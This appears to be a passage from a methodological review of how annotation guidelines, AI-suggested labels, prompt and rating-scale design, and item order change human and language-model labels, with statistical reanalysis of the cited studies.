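| What counted as linguistic bias | Example that participants saw | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded words that make readers like or dislike someone | "Police crushed a mob after midnight." | 3.77 |
| Grammar that shifts or hides responsibility | "Disability benefits were cut by 8%." | 3.40 |
| Demeaning labels for people | "The neighborhood is being overrun by junkies." | 2.97 |

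These are different constructs, since an article can use loaded words without demeaning anyone, so the ratings should differ. The top and bottom rows differ by 0.80 points, although the paper also gives the gap as 0.84. Across all categories, two people who rated the same article under the same definition differed by 1.36 points on average. The largest gap between definitions was about 0.3 points for gender bias and 0.2 for political and context bias.

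The researchers also tested whether more detail changes ratings. Half of the participants read a short definition with one example, and the other half read a longer version with three examples. The longer version was meant to keep the same meaning, so any shift in ratings would be an artifact. The only detectable shift was for linguistic bias, where ratings rose from 3.24 with the short definition to 3.50 with the long one.

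But that shift is hard to classify. The long definition of demeaning labels includes the sentence "This also covers labels that reduce a person to one negative trait", and one of its extra examples is "tree-huggers". A participant who had read only the short definition might reasonably not count "tree-huggers" as demeaning, in which case the longer one widened the construct. The effect of length differed between the three linguistic definitions, and the public ratings could be used to check whether it was largest for this one.

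The statistical tests also need a correction, because they account for repeated ratings of the same article but not for repeated ratings by the same person. If one person's six ratings in a category correlate at 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5. Dividing the F statistics by 2.5 leaves linguistic bias (48.6 to 19.4) and gender bias (11.6 to 4.7) above the significance threshold of about 3.0, but puts context bias (4.0 to 1.6) and political bias (3.2 to 1.3) below it. The effect of length on linguistic bias drops from 3.8 standard errors to 2.4, which is weak evidence after tests in four categories.

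The same correction makes the null results for length less informative. For political bias, the 95% margin of error on the effect of length becomes about 0.2 points, as large as the biggest gap between definitions in that category. Although the experiment shows that changing the construct can matter a lot, it doesn't show that extra detail is harmless.

Wessel and colleagues also found that, in three of the four categories, definitions mattered most for articles with middling average ratings. This fits the idea that borderline items are the most sensitive to definitions, but the pattern is partly a result of averaging, since an article rated 1 under one definition and 6 under another averages 3.5.

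### Definitions of an argument

Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, ran an earlier randomized experiment on definitions. Argument mining is the automatic detection of arguments in text. The researchers recruited 1,013 Americans, balanced by gender and political leaning, and randomly assigned each person one of four sets of guidelines. Each person then saw about ten sentences from a set of 600 about cloning or the minimum wage.

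The guidelines came from four existing projects. Under the loosest, any opinionated claim qualified. Another covered statements that directly support or contest the topic, and a third covered evidence or reasoning for or against it. The strictest covered only evidence that clearly supports or contests the topic.

Annotators found the fewest arguments under the strictest guidelines. Three of four called "The White House proposed to increase minimum wages to $10.10" a claim under the loosest guidelines, but all four rejected it under the strictest. The rejections are correct under the strictest definition because the sentence offers no evidence for or against a minimum wage.

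The overall differences are harder to interpret, because the guidelines varied in more than their definitions. Two of the four asked annotators whether an argument was for or against the topic. Some explained what to reject, while others explained what not to accept. A difference in results between two sets of guidelines could therefore reflect both a change in what annotators were asked to identify and an effect of the format, and the experiment can't separate the two.

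The paper's main claim is that guidelines change how much social groups disagree. Conservative men labeled more sentences as arguments than other groups did under the three stricter sets of guidelines, but not under the loosest. Differences by gender and politics were statistically significant under the same three sets only. But the researchers tested each set separately, and finding a significant gap under one set but not another doesn't show that the gaps differ.

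Their tests also treat all labels as independent. With about 9.5 labels per annotator and a correlation of 0.1 between labels from the same annotator, a p-value of 0.01 on a question with three answer options would rise to about 0.08. Some of the reported p-values are much smaller and would remain significant.

An earlier pilot study gives another reason for doubt. It used the same four sets of guidelines on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, but didn't balance the annotator groups. Liberal women labeled 71.4% of sentences as arguments and conservative men 46.0%, the reverse of the pattern in the main study. Some groups had very few annotators, in one case only one, so the pilot can't refute the main study, but it shows how easily a few individuals' labels can look like a group difference. The strictest guidelines led annotators to label the fewest sentences as arguments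 in both studies (49.6% in the pilot, against 55.5% to 63.9% for the others), so the effect of the definition is better supported.

The definition also changed how well a model appeared to perform. The researchers trained a classifier on about 17,000 sentences that an earlier project had labeled using the evidence-or-reasoning definition. They measured its performance by F1, which combines the share of flagged sentences that are arguments with the share of arguments that the model flags. The model scored 0.69 to 0.72 on new labels collected under that definition, but only 0.58 to 0.60 on labels collected under the strictest one. Part of this drop may arise because F1 tends to be lower when fewer sentences count as arguments.

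Task designs can also produce different labels even when they are meant to measure the same construct. *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023) compares two task designs for labeling the unstated link between pieces of text, such as cause or contrast. Each design identified some types of link better than others. Classifiers had more trouble generalizing from one design to the other than from one domain of text to another.

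### Telling annotators who wrote the tweet

Some words that outsiders find offensive are harmless in African American English (AAE). In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) tested whether annotators would judge tweets differently if they knew the dialect or the author's likely race. For each of 1,351 tweets, five Mechanical Turk workers per condition answered whether the tweet seemed offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone.

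In the control condition, workers saw only the tweet. In the dialect condition, a line below the tweet identified it as probably AAE. In the race condition, a line above it described the author as "likely Black/African American". The table shows the answers for tweets in AAE.

| Condition | Workers | Offensive to you: yes | Maybe | Offensive to anyone: yes | Maybe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 110 | 26.9% | 12.5% | 42.5% | 25.1% |
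| Dialect | 143 | 23.2% | 12.8% | 33.1% | 22.7% |
| Race | 81 | 18.0% | 15.0% | 30.1% | 28.4% |

The race condition lowered "offensive to anyone" ratings by 12.4 points. Changing the question from "you" to "anyone" made a larger difference, 15.6 points in the control condition. The two questions measure different things, since a person can find a tweet harmless and still know that others would object to it.

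The 12.4-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper doesn't report how many tweets were in AAE, but if half were, the gap would be about 5 standard errors, assuming a ρ of 0.1 and equal workloads. Workers could label as many tweets as they liked, so a few may have supplied many of the labels. If that tripled the effective number of labels per worker, the gap would still be about 3 standard errors.

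A bigger worry is that Sap and colleagues used different workers for each condition but don't mention assigning them at random. They also report the shift only for tweets in AAE. If the new instructions also made workers more lenient toward other tweets, the effect would have little to do with dialect.

It is also hard to say what kind of effect this is, because workers in the dialect and race conditions read both a label for each tweet and instructions explaining that certain words "are considered harmless" in AAE or when Black people use them. The race instructions also included worked examples, each with the tweet author's race and the correct answer.

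Knowing the dialect may have helped workers understand the tweets and so apply the same construct more accurately. They may instead have followed a new rule that certain words don't count, which changes the construct. Or they may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, a possibility the researchers raise, which would make the effect an artifact. An experiment could separate the first two explanations by showing the dialect with and without the sentence about harmless words. Adding a false dialect label to some tweets would show how much workers rely on the label rather than the text.

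*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) still cites this result as evidence that part of the bias against AAE comes from annotation. That is a fair reading, but the experiment doesn't show that better instructions would fix a classifier's bias, because Sap and colleagues trained classifiers only on the older labels. One of these, trained on the collection that later supplied the tweets for both layout experiments, labeled 46.3% of non-offensive AAE tweets offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English.

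*Activating the Annotator* (2026) describes a related design, in which annotators think about their own identity instead of the post author's. One group completes identity-related stages before labeling ambiguous posts, while the control group discloses its background only after labeling. Both groups use the same label categories, so their labels are less likely to measure different things. The posts are deliberately hard to label, so any effect would probably be smaller on ordinary posts.

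### Examples that annotators copy

Some annotators write items instead of labeling them, such as questions that test whether an AI system understands a passage. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, compared the instructions for 14 datasets made this way with the finished data. In one task, about how long events last, all three examples in the instructions used the phrase "how long", as did 87.6% of the questions in the dataset. On average, the most common pattern in a dataset's instructions appeared in 72.7% of its examples and about 60% of the collected items.

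This comparison was made after the fact, and "how long" is also the natural way to ask about duration. The researchers therefore asked ten graduate students to write five questions for each of two tasks, with and without examples in the instructions. In the duration task, 68% of questions used "how long" with examples and 38% without. In a task about identifying whom or what a passage refers to, 32% used "What is the name" with examples and 8% without. "How long" was common even without examples, but the examples seem to have made it much more common. They were there only to illustrate the task, so their effect on the wording is clearly an artifact.

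The experiment is tiny, though. The paper doesn't mention random assignment, and a rate of 38% is possible with 50 questions (19 of them) but not with 25 (9.5), so all ten students probably wrote questions both with and without examples. Students who saw the examples first might have kept copying them, which would shrink the gap. The 30-point difference in the duration task is 3.2 standard errors if the questions are independent, but only 1.8 if questions by the same student correlate at 0.5. A correlation that high is plausible because people tend to repeat their own phrasing.

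Parmar and colleagues also trained models only on questions that matched the pattern in the instructions, then tested them on questions with and without it. On DROP, a numerical reasoning dataset, the model scored 75.7 on questions with the pattern and 31.8 on those without it. When trained on all the questions, it scored 76.0 with the pattern and 78.9 without it. The low score therefore arose because the model had not learned to answer questions without the pattern, not because those questions were harder.

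Other gaps may exist just because the questions without the pattern are harder. On QUOREF, the dataset with the "What is the name" questions, a larger model scored 92.1 on questions with the pattern and 81.1 on those without it, and training on all the questions left both scores unchanged.

The paper concludes that larger models are less sensitive to these patterns, because their average score fell by 8.3% on questions without the pattern, compared with 24.5% for smaller models. But only the smaller models' average includes DROP. Without it, their score fell by about 16%, so the conclusion holds, but the difference between larger and smaller models is about half as large.

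This study tested examples in a writing task, although Wessel and colleagues cite it as showing that the level of detail in guidelines changes labels. Evidence about examples in labeling tasks is thinner. *LazyReview A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews* (2025) describes guidelines for labeling careless criticism in reviews of scientific papers. The researchers revised the guidelines over successive rounds and added positive examples in the third. By then they had changed the source guidelines and some label names, and the annotators had gained practice, so a comparison between rounds can't isolate the effect of the examples. A randomized test would give new annotators the final guidelines with or without the examples.

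## Experiments in which an AI model suggests or supplies the label

Many annotators now start with a label suggested by a model, called a pre-annotation, which they accept or correct. These suggestions could change the final labels because people tend to stay close to the first plausible answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring, and because accepting a suggestion usually takes less effort than replacing it.

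### Checking emission figures

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered experiment with 2,784 annotators from Prolific. Each screen showed a table from a company report and a line such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI. Is this correct?" (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions, such as those from business travel.) Annotators clicked "correct" or "incorrect". The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, imitating errors that a language model had made on similar tables. Experts had already established the right figures.

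The experiment combined three manipulations into eight conditions. Half of the annotators had to type the right figure whenever they clicked "incorrect", while the other half only had to click. Half saw three correct suggestions at the start, and the others saw three wrong ones. Half could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 in pay, by being among the most accurate 10%.

The researchers measured performance on the remaining seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right. Overcorrection is the share of right suggestions that an annotator rejects, and undercorrection is the share of wrong suggestions that an annotator accepts. Someone who rejects one of the three right suggestions and accepts one of the four wrong ones has 33% overcorrection, 25% undercorrection and an accuracy of 5/7, or 71%. Someone who clicks "incorrect" every time would have an accuracy of 4/7, or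 57%.

Annotators made fewer corrections when they had to type a figure, much as survey respondents say yes to fewer filter questions when a yes leads to follow-up questions. They accepted more wrong suggestions (undercorrection) but rejected fewer right ones (overcorrection). Averaged over the other two manipulations, the regression coefficients in Beck's thesis correspond to roughly 4 points more undercorrection and 7 points less overcorrection. With three right suggestions and four wrong ones, these changes nearly cancel out.

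Accuracy was slightly higher when annotators had to type a figure, at 68% against 66% (p = 0.028). The unrounded gap is probably nearer 1.3 points, since individual accuracy varied by about 15 points and a two-point gap would have given a much smaller p-value. The regression showed no difference in accuracy, but it controlled for time spent on the task, and annotators took longer when they had to type figures. Controlling for something that the manipulation changed can hide part of its effect, so the simple comparison between randomized groups gives the better estimate. Fewer corrections did not mean worse labels in either analysis.

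That result depends on how often the suggestions are right. If nine in ten were right and the two rates changed by the same amounts, requiring a figure would raise accuracy by about 6 points. If nearly all were wrong, it would lower accuracy.

The result may also depend heavily on one table, from BlackBerry. Its suggested figure was right, but only 21% of annotators handled it correctly, because they had to know the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. This was probably one of the three right suggestions used to measure overcorrection, and if so, it accounts for about 26 percentage points of the overcorrection rate. Some annotators who would otherwise have wrongly rejected the figure may have accepted it because they couldn't find a better one to type. Results for each table by condition would show whether this explains the drop in overcorrection.

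Accuracy here also measures only whether annotators correctly identified which suggestions were wrong, not whether they typed the right figures, which someone building a dataset also needs. Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the flagged ones, so that annotators don't make extra work for themselves by flagging an error.

### First impressions, bonuses and attitudes

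Neither the early errors nor the bonus clearly affected how annotators treated later suggestions. The standard error for undercorrection was about one point, and both average effects estimated in the thesis were within half a point of zero, so effects of more than two or three points are unlikely. A larger bonus, or one that more people expected to win, might still work. In the thesis, the bonus seemed to reduce corrections further when annotators also had to type figures, the opposite of its purpose. But the regressions tested 16 interaction terms on four overlapping outcomes, so this could easily be chance.

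Annotators' attitudes toward AI predicted their performance. Some of them had answered six questions about AI and automation at least a week before the task. In the thesis's regression, those whose attitudes were more favorable than the median accepted about 7 percentage points more of the wrong suggestions and were about 3 percentage points less accurate. Attitudes were not randomly assigned, so skeptical annotators may have been more careful for other reasons.

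In the journal version, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors, but the thesis table doesn't support that ranking. In that table, the accuracy coefficient is −0.12 for favorable attitudes, −0.35 for Black annotators compared with Asian American ones, and at least 0.27 for each slower quarter of annotators compared with the fastest. The later analysis divided attitudes into quartiles instead of halves, which could show a larger gap between the extremes.

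The main limitation is that every annotator saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show whether suggestions made the labels better or worse. The researchers also didn't train a model on the labels.

### Suggestions in a subjective task

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators, including a group that saw no AI suggestions. Most of the annotators labeled themes in 200 quotes from New Yorkers' conversations about COVID-19 and vaccines. They chose from 20 labels, such as "Family & Friends" for people who influenced a health decision. Five annotators read each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

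The control group saw only the quote. A second group also saw labels suggested by GPT-4, a third saw the same suggestions with a note that they came from AI, and a fourth saw the suggested labels already highlighted on the form.

Without suggestions, the majority of annotators chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had picked. With suggestions, the majority chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions. All five annotators agreed with GPT-4's label 8% of the time without suggestions and 38% of the time when the form highlighted that label. Suggestions made annotators more confident but didn't save time, although annotators who saw them also had to answer an extra question about the suggestions' quality.

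The changes altered what the data appeared to show about vaccine decisions. Without suggestions, annotators found four quotes in which people said they based their decisions on data, fewer than for either of the other two personal motives. With text suggestions, they found 19, which tied that motive for second place.

### How suggestions inflate a model's score

Schroeder and colleagues then scored the models against the human labels. GPT-4 had an average F1 score of 0.47 against labels from the control group and 0.79 against labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions as text. For Llama 3.1 70B, which supplied suggestions to a separate group, the corresponding scores were 0.44 and 0.79.

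GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, and only the human labels used to score them changed. Suppose a model gives a label to 20 quotes and unassisted annotators give it to 20, with 9 in common. F1 is 2 × 9/(20 + 20) = 0.45. If the annotators see the model's suggestions, they might add 7 of its other labels and drop 6 of their own that it didn't suggest. They now have 21 labels, 16 of them shared with the model, and F1 rises to 2 × 16/(20 + 21) = 0.78 even though the model hasn't improved. Having several annotators check each suggestion doesn't prevent this if they all see the same one, and their agreement with each other will rise too.

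The assisted labels were not necessarily worse. Unassisted annotators had to search through 20 checkboxes, and people often skip options in such lists, so some suggestions may have reminded assisted annotators of labels that fit. GPT-4 and Llama also agreed more with each other (0.62) than with the control group, either because both gave correct labels that people missed or because both made the same mistakes. Community workers had written the label definitions and labeled quotes from these conversations themselves. Comparing their labels with those of the assisted and unassisted annotators would help distinguish these explanations.

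The two experiments can't be compared directly to test whether suggestions influence subjective labels more than factual ones, because only the emissions task had known answers and only the vaccine task had an unassisted group. In the emissions task, annotators caught 82% of misspelled figures and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the counting rules. People may resist a bad suggestion when they can see the contradiction on the screen and accept it when they have to use judgment. However, there were only ten tables, and each type of error appeared in very few of them.

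### Changing the task for an AI annotator

Schroeder and colleagues used a single style of prompt to generate their suggestions. If the suggestions depended on the prompt's wording, annotators who accepted them let that wording affect the labels without ever seeing it. Many researchers now use a model's labels without a human check, so it matters how much those labels depend on the prompt.

In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models label the same 3,000 tweets used in the 2023 human experiment. They used two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o-mini), two from Mistral (Medium 3.5 and Large 3) and three Llama models (Llama 4 and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1). The 12 task designs varied whether the questions about hate speech and offensive language came in one request, in either order, or in separate requests, whether tweets appeared one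 at a time or in groups of six, and whether the model gave a confidence score with each label. Each model labeled every tweet three times under each design.

The repeated runs provide the baseline that the human experiment lacked. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance much as Krippendorff's alpha does. The median kappa was 0.91 between runs of the same design and 0.76 between designs. For a model that labels 30% of tweets hateful, this means about 4% of labels change between runs and about 10% between designs. The comparison between designs used each model's most common label from three runs, which removes some of the random variation. The effect of changing the design may therefore be even larger relative to the baseline.

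Showing models six tweets at once lowered the share of offensive labels by an average of 5.9 percentage points. Asking both questions in one request, with offensive language first, raised the share of offensive labels by 2.7 points and hate labels by 2.3, apparently compared with separate requests. Asking for confidence raised the share of offensive labels by 2.3 points and lowered that of hate labels by 1.0. The effects behind these averages differed widely between models. Grouping tweets raised the share of hate labels in three models and lowered it in four, so no single correction would work for all of them.

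The choice of model often mattered more than the design. GPT-5.4 labeled 18.6% of the tweets hateful on average, and GPT-4o-mini labeled 39.8% hateful. Across all combinations of model and design, the share ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%.

Reiter and colleagues calculate that the choice of design and model makes the variance of the estimated share 77 times what sampling error alone would produce for offensive language, and 111 times for hate speech. These factors depend on the number of tweets, because a larger sample shrinks only the sampling error. With 300 tweets instead of 3,000, the factor of 77 would be about 9, so the shifts in percentage points are easier to interpret.

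### Are models more sensitive than people?

Label shares varied more across designs for the models (standard deviation 5.6 to 5.7 points) than across the five screens in the human experiment (2.7 to 3.3 points). The human figures can be reproduced from the published shares. However, the two experiments varied different things, and people never labeled tweets in groups of six or gave confidence scores. Each human condition also averaged over roughly 180 annotators, whose individual reactions partly cancel out, whereas each model acts as a single annotator.

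The models' labels were nevertheless more consistent across designs than people's labels were across screens. The models' median kappa was 0.76, while alpha for the human majority labels never exceeded 0.74. The total for a label can change more even when fewer individual labels change, if most of the changes go in the same direction. A new prompt may make a model stricter on borderline tweets overall, whereas much of the disagreement between groups of people is ordinary variation that averages out.

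Other studies vary the wording or the order of options. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) finds that prompts with the same meaning can produce different labels, especially in tasks that require interpretation. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini were all somewhat sensitive to which of two business models came first.

### Rating scales for AI annotators

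In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) varied only the scale on which models scored texts for political leaning, sentiment or toxicity. They tested GPT 5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8 27B and GLM 5.3 Flash. The 16 scales differed in how many points they had, whether they allowed decimals, and whether they included negative numbers. They converted all scores to a range from 0 to 1 and divided that range into three equal categories, such as "not toxic", "moderately toxic" and "extremely toxic".

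Changing one feature of the scale moved scores by about 0.10 on average and put about 20% of texts in a different category. These figures include the ordinary variation that would occur if a model used the same scale twice.

Rounding also explains some of the movement. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, rounding them to 0, 0.5 or 1 moves them by 0.125 on average and changes the category of 17% of texts. Switching between decimals and whole numbers on a three-point scale had a similar effect, moving scores by 0.146 and changing the category of roughly 18% to 20% of texts. But rounding can't explain the results on 21-point scales, where it would move scores by only about 0.01 and change the category of 2% of texts. On those scales, scores moved by 0.078 and at least 18% of texts changed category.

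Toxicity was the most sensitive, with 29% to 40% of texts changing category, compared with 8% to 10% for sentiment. Negative numbers had the largest effect on toxicity scores. The models seemed to use zero for "not toxic" even on scales where it was the midpoint. A harmless comment scored 0 counts as "not toxic" on a scale from 0 to 10, but as "moderately toxic" on a scale from −5 to 5. The model may therefore have judged such comments the same way both times, even though their category changed.

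In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested gpt-oss 120b, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 27B and GLM-5.3. They, too, found that toxicity ratings were more sensitive to design choices than sentiment ratings, and that toxicity scores were too high on a scale from −3 to 3. Yet they consider most of these models reliable, because the average rating under a given design typically differed from the human average by only 0.11 points on a seven-point scale.

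The two papers' results conflict less than they seem to. Jo and colleagues measured how far individual scores moved, and their shift of 0.10 on a range from 0 to 1 equals 0.6 points on a scale from 1 to 7. The 0.11 figure is a difference between averages, in which high and low scores cancel out. The choice of scale therefore matters less for estimating a forum's average toxicity than for deciding which comments to remove. Still, changing the scale alone shifted averages by up to 0.93 points.

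Two studies reached different conclusions about detailed prompts. Jo and colleagues found that a rubric listing aspects of toxicity did not make scores more stable across scales. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that longer prompts reduced the average error for toxicity from 0.21 to 0.12 points. Their longest prompts explained the values on the scale and gave scored examples, so they may have helped by showing the models how to use the scale rather than what toxicity means.

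In a more factual task, the same ten models marked 600 answers to difficult exam questions right or wrong by comparing them with the correct answers. Their average accuracy was 96.5%. Detailed prompts lowered "leniency", the share of a model's mistakes in which it accepted a wrong answer, by 28.9 percentage points. A model with average accuracy makes only about 21 mistakes, so this change amounts to roughly six answers out of 600.

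The accuracy figure is also partly circular. For 553 of the answers, the researchers treated a verdict as correct if at least 90% of the model and prompt combinations had given it, so a mistake shared by nearly all of them would count as a success. Such mistakes are probably rare here because the models had access to the correct answer. In a task like hate speech labeling, which has no such answer to consult, the same procedure would give models higher scores for agreeing with each other.

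## Item order and drift during a labeling session

People who label tweets can get tired, and they can compare each tweet with the previous one. The same tweet might therefore get a different label at the end of a session than at the start, or after a vicious tweet than after a harmless one. These effects don't arise when an AI model receives each tweet in a separate request.

Four processes could make an item's label depend on when it appears in a session. Drift is a change in labeling that depends on how many items the annotator has already labeled, regardless of what they were. Fatigue, boredom and practice can cause it. Contrast and assimilation depend on what the previous items were like. The gambler's fallacy depends on the annotator's own previous answers. Someone who expects about half the answers to be yes, and has just given three yeses in a row, may feel that a no is due.

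| Process | Expected pattern when tweets come in random order |
|---|---|
| Drift | "Hateful" labels become steadily more or less common with position |
| Contrast | A tweet gets fewer "hateful" labels after a vicious tweet |
| Assimilation | A tweet gets more "hateful" labels after a vicious tweet |
| Gambler's fallacy | An annotator who has just answered "hateful" does so less often on the next tweet, and less still after several such answers |

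Contrast and the gambler's fallacy both make neighboring labels differ. A researcher can tell them apart by comparing tweets that follow the same label. If an annotator calls both a mild tweet and an extreme one hateful, contrast should affect the next label more after the extreme tweet, while the gambler's fallacy should affect it equally after either. Drift can look like assimilation, because an annotator whose standards change slowly will judge neighboring tweets by similar standards.

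### Fewer "yes" labels later in the batch

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, went back to the 2023 tweet experiment, in which annotators in five conditions labeled batches of 50 tweets. They fitted a straight line to the labels:

P(yes) = a + b × position

With each further tweet, from position 1 to 50, the probability of a hate speech label fell by 0.057 percentage points (standard error 0.015) and the probability of an offensive language label fell by 0.090 points (standard error 0.016). The researchers estimated that the fiftieth tweet was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labeled hate speech and 4.5 points less likely to be labeled offensive.

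They then estimated a separate slope for each condition. The table converts these slopes into the change from the first tweet to the fiftieth, in percentage points. Asterisks mark the five slopes, out of ten, that the paper reports as significant.

| Condition | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| A: both labels on one screen | −1.9 | −5.9* |
| B: hate speech, then offensive language, for each tweet | −1.5 | −5.3* |
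| C: offensive language, then hate speech, for each tweet | −3.4* | −6.8* |
| D: all tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | −1.5 | −0.8 |
| E: all tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | −5.8* | −3.2 |

Hate labels became significantly less frequent during the session only in the two conditions where the question about offensive language came first. Offensive labels did not show a matching pattern. Beck and colleagues conclude that fatigue or boredom may be the main cause, because context effects should have differed more systematically between conditions.

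### The same order for everyone

Beck and colleagues shuffled the 3,000 tweets into 60 batches, but all 15 annotators who labeled a batch (three in each condition) saw its tweets in the same order. Only 60 different tweets therefore appeared at each position. If the tweets near the end happened to be milder, "yes" labels would become less common even if no annotator's judgment changed. The researchers acknowledge that the fixed order keeps them from testing causes, but it also seriously weakens the evidence that there is an effect.

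The published standard errors don't reflect this. If all labels were independent, the standard error of the slope would be

SE = √(p(1 − p)) / (s√n)

where p is the share of yes labels, s is the standard deviation of the positions (14.4) and n is the number of labels (44,550). With p = 0.30 for hate speech this gives 0.00015, and with p = 0.56 for offensive language it gives 0.00016. Both match the paper, so its tests appear to count 15 labels of one tweet as if they came from 15 different tweets.

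Labels of the same tweet resemble each other, because some tweets are plainly hateful and others plainly harmless. If their correlation is 0.4, the design effect is 1 + 14 × 0.4 = 6.6, and the standard errors grow by a factor of √6.6 ≈ 2.6. The t-values then shrink from −3.8 to −1.5 for hate speech and from −5.6 to −2.2 for offensive language. The drop in hate labels could easily be chance, and the drop in offensive labels is only just significant. Differences in leniency between annotators mattered a lot for comparing screens, but they matter little here because nearly every annotator labeled a tweet at every position.

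The correlation of 0.4 is an assumption. As a rough check, the majority labels that Kern and colleagues compared across conditions had an average alpha of 0.53 for hate speech and 0.69 for offensive language. Single labels agree less than majorities of three, so their correlations are probably about 0.3 to 0.4 for hate speech and 0.4 to 0.55 for offensive language. With those correlations, the t-values would be between −1.7 and −1.5 for hate speech and between −2.2 and −1.9 for offensive language.

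The public data in *Tweet Annotation Sensitivity Experiment 2* could be used to check these guesses. If the earlier project's annotators also gave fewer hate labels to the tweets that appeared late in the batch, then chance in the order of the tweets explains at least part of the slope.

Beck and colleagues repeated the regression with controls for annotator, batch or condition, and the slopes barely changed. Every batch has one tweet at each position, so these controls are almost unrelated to position and could hardly have changed the slopes. A useful control would have to measure the tweets themselves, as the earlier labels do.

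### Comparing slopes between conditions

Comparing the conditions gives better evidence of a position effect, because annotators in all five saw the same tweets at the same positions. A run of mild tweets near the end would lower the labels in every condition. Offensive labels fell by an average of 6.0 points in conditions A to C but by 2.0 in D and E. That gap is about 3 standard errors, assuming a within-tweet correlation of 0.4 and similar slopes for different annotators. Position therefore probably affected offensive labels in some conditions. Annotators in A to C had to keep both definitions in mind for every tweet, which may have tired them faster, but the comparison between A to C and D and E is post hoc.

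Labels were rarer on the second pass in D and E, but judging by the fitted lines, neither fatigue nor repetition explains the drop for both labels. For offensive language, the share of yes labels fell from 60% to 57% during a first pass and from 55% to 54% during a second. The share was already lower at the start of the second pass, as expected if repetition were the cause. For hate speech, the share fell from 34% to 33% during a first pass and from 35% to 29% during a second. Annotators starting a second pass gave about the same share of yes labels as those starting a first, but gave fewer as the pass went on, which looks more like fatigue.

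### When one label depends on the last

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for carry-over from one item to the next in existing datasets. Their model predicts a worker's label from the label that the same worker gave just before:

current label = β₀ + β₁ × previous label + β₂ × expert label

The expert label controls for the item's correct label, so β₁ should be zero if order doesn't matter. A positive β₁ means neighboring labels are too similar, and a negative one means they are too different. For yes/no labels, the researchers used a logistic version of the model. The table gives β₁ for the workers they classed as good.

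| Task | Type of label | Items per batch | β₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | Yes/no | 20 | −0.17 (p < 0.05) |
| Which of two events came first? | Two options | 10 | −0.57 (p < 0.001) |
| How strong is each emotion in a headline? | Mostly 0 to 100 | 10 | −0.01 (not significant) |
| How well does a translation keep the meaning? | 0 to 100 | 100 | +0.03 (p < 0.001) |

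The effect on the event task is large. A worker with a 50% chance of giving an answer after the opposite answer would have a 36% chance of giving it after the same answer. Mathur and colleagues attribute the negative values to contrast or the gambler's fallacy. The gambler's fallacy seems more likely for this task, because the order of two events isn't a matter of degree, so one pair probably wouldn't make the next look different by comparison. However, the ten workers who labeled each item had all seen the same item before it, and Mathur and colleagues mention no correction for this, so the p-values may be too small.

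The emotion task may show no effect because workers rated each headline on seven scales, so six other ratings came between one anger rating and the next. In the translation task, β₁ fell from 0.044 in the first third of the batch to 0.015 in the last third, perhaps because workers relied less on the previous score once they had decided how to use the scale.

The small β₁ of 0.03 probably understates the bias. The translation task had no expert labels, so the researchers used the average score of at least 15 workers instead. Those workers had all seen the translations in the same order, so the average already contained any bias they shared. In a direct comparison, translations that followed a high-scoring one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low-scoring one. Averaging 15 workers' scores reduced the gap only to 0.12.

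One proposed remedy is to shuffle the items separately for each worker. A translation then follows a good one for some workers and a bad one for others, and the biases cancel out as the number of workers grows. Separate shuffling also keeps drift from consistently biasing the labels of particular items, but drift still affects the overall share of each label. Shuffling doesn't help much when each item gets only one label.

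### Studies with a separate order for each annotator

*Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process* (Toker, Sarne and Schler, 2024) reports experiments in which 1,640 annotators scored product and hotel reviews from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). In several groups, each person saw the reviews in a different random order. Error was measured as the distance between an annotator's score and the average score that a large group had given the same review. It was 19% larger over the first five reviews than over the last five. The difference can't be due to which reviews came first, since every review appeared early for some people and late for others. Annotators' scores moved closer to the large group's average within 15 reviews, which suggests practice rather than fatigue.

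Other groups saw two or three extreme reviews first. Groups that started with very positive reviews gave lower scores, and groups that started with very negative ones gave higher scores, which is a contrast effect. If the averages exclude these opening reviews, part of the gap may arise because removing the most positive reviews leaves a more negative set.

Toker and colleagues also tested a remedy in which each session started with three practice reviews chosen to give a balanced impression. The average error was 0.58 without practice reviews, 0.54 with three random ones and 0.47 with the chosen ones, so most of the benefit came from how the reviews were chosen. The researchers had derived their selection rules from food reviews, but the same rules also reduced error for hotel reviews, from 0.21 to 0.16.

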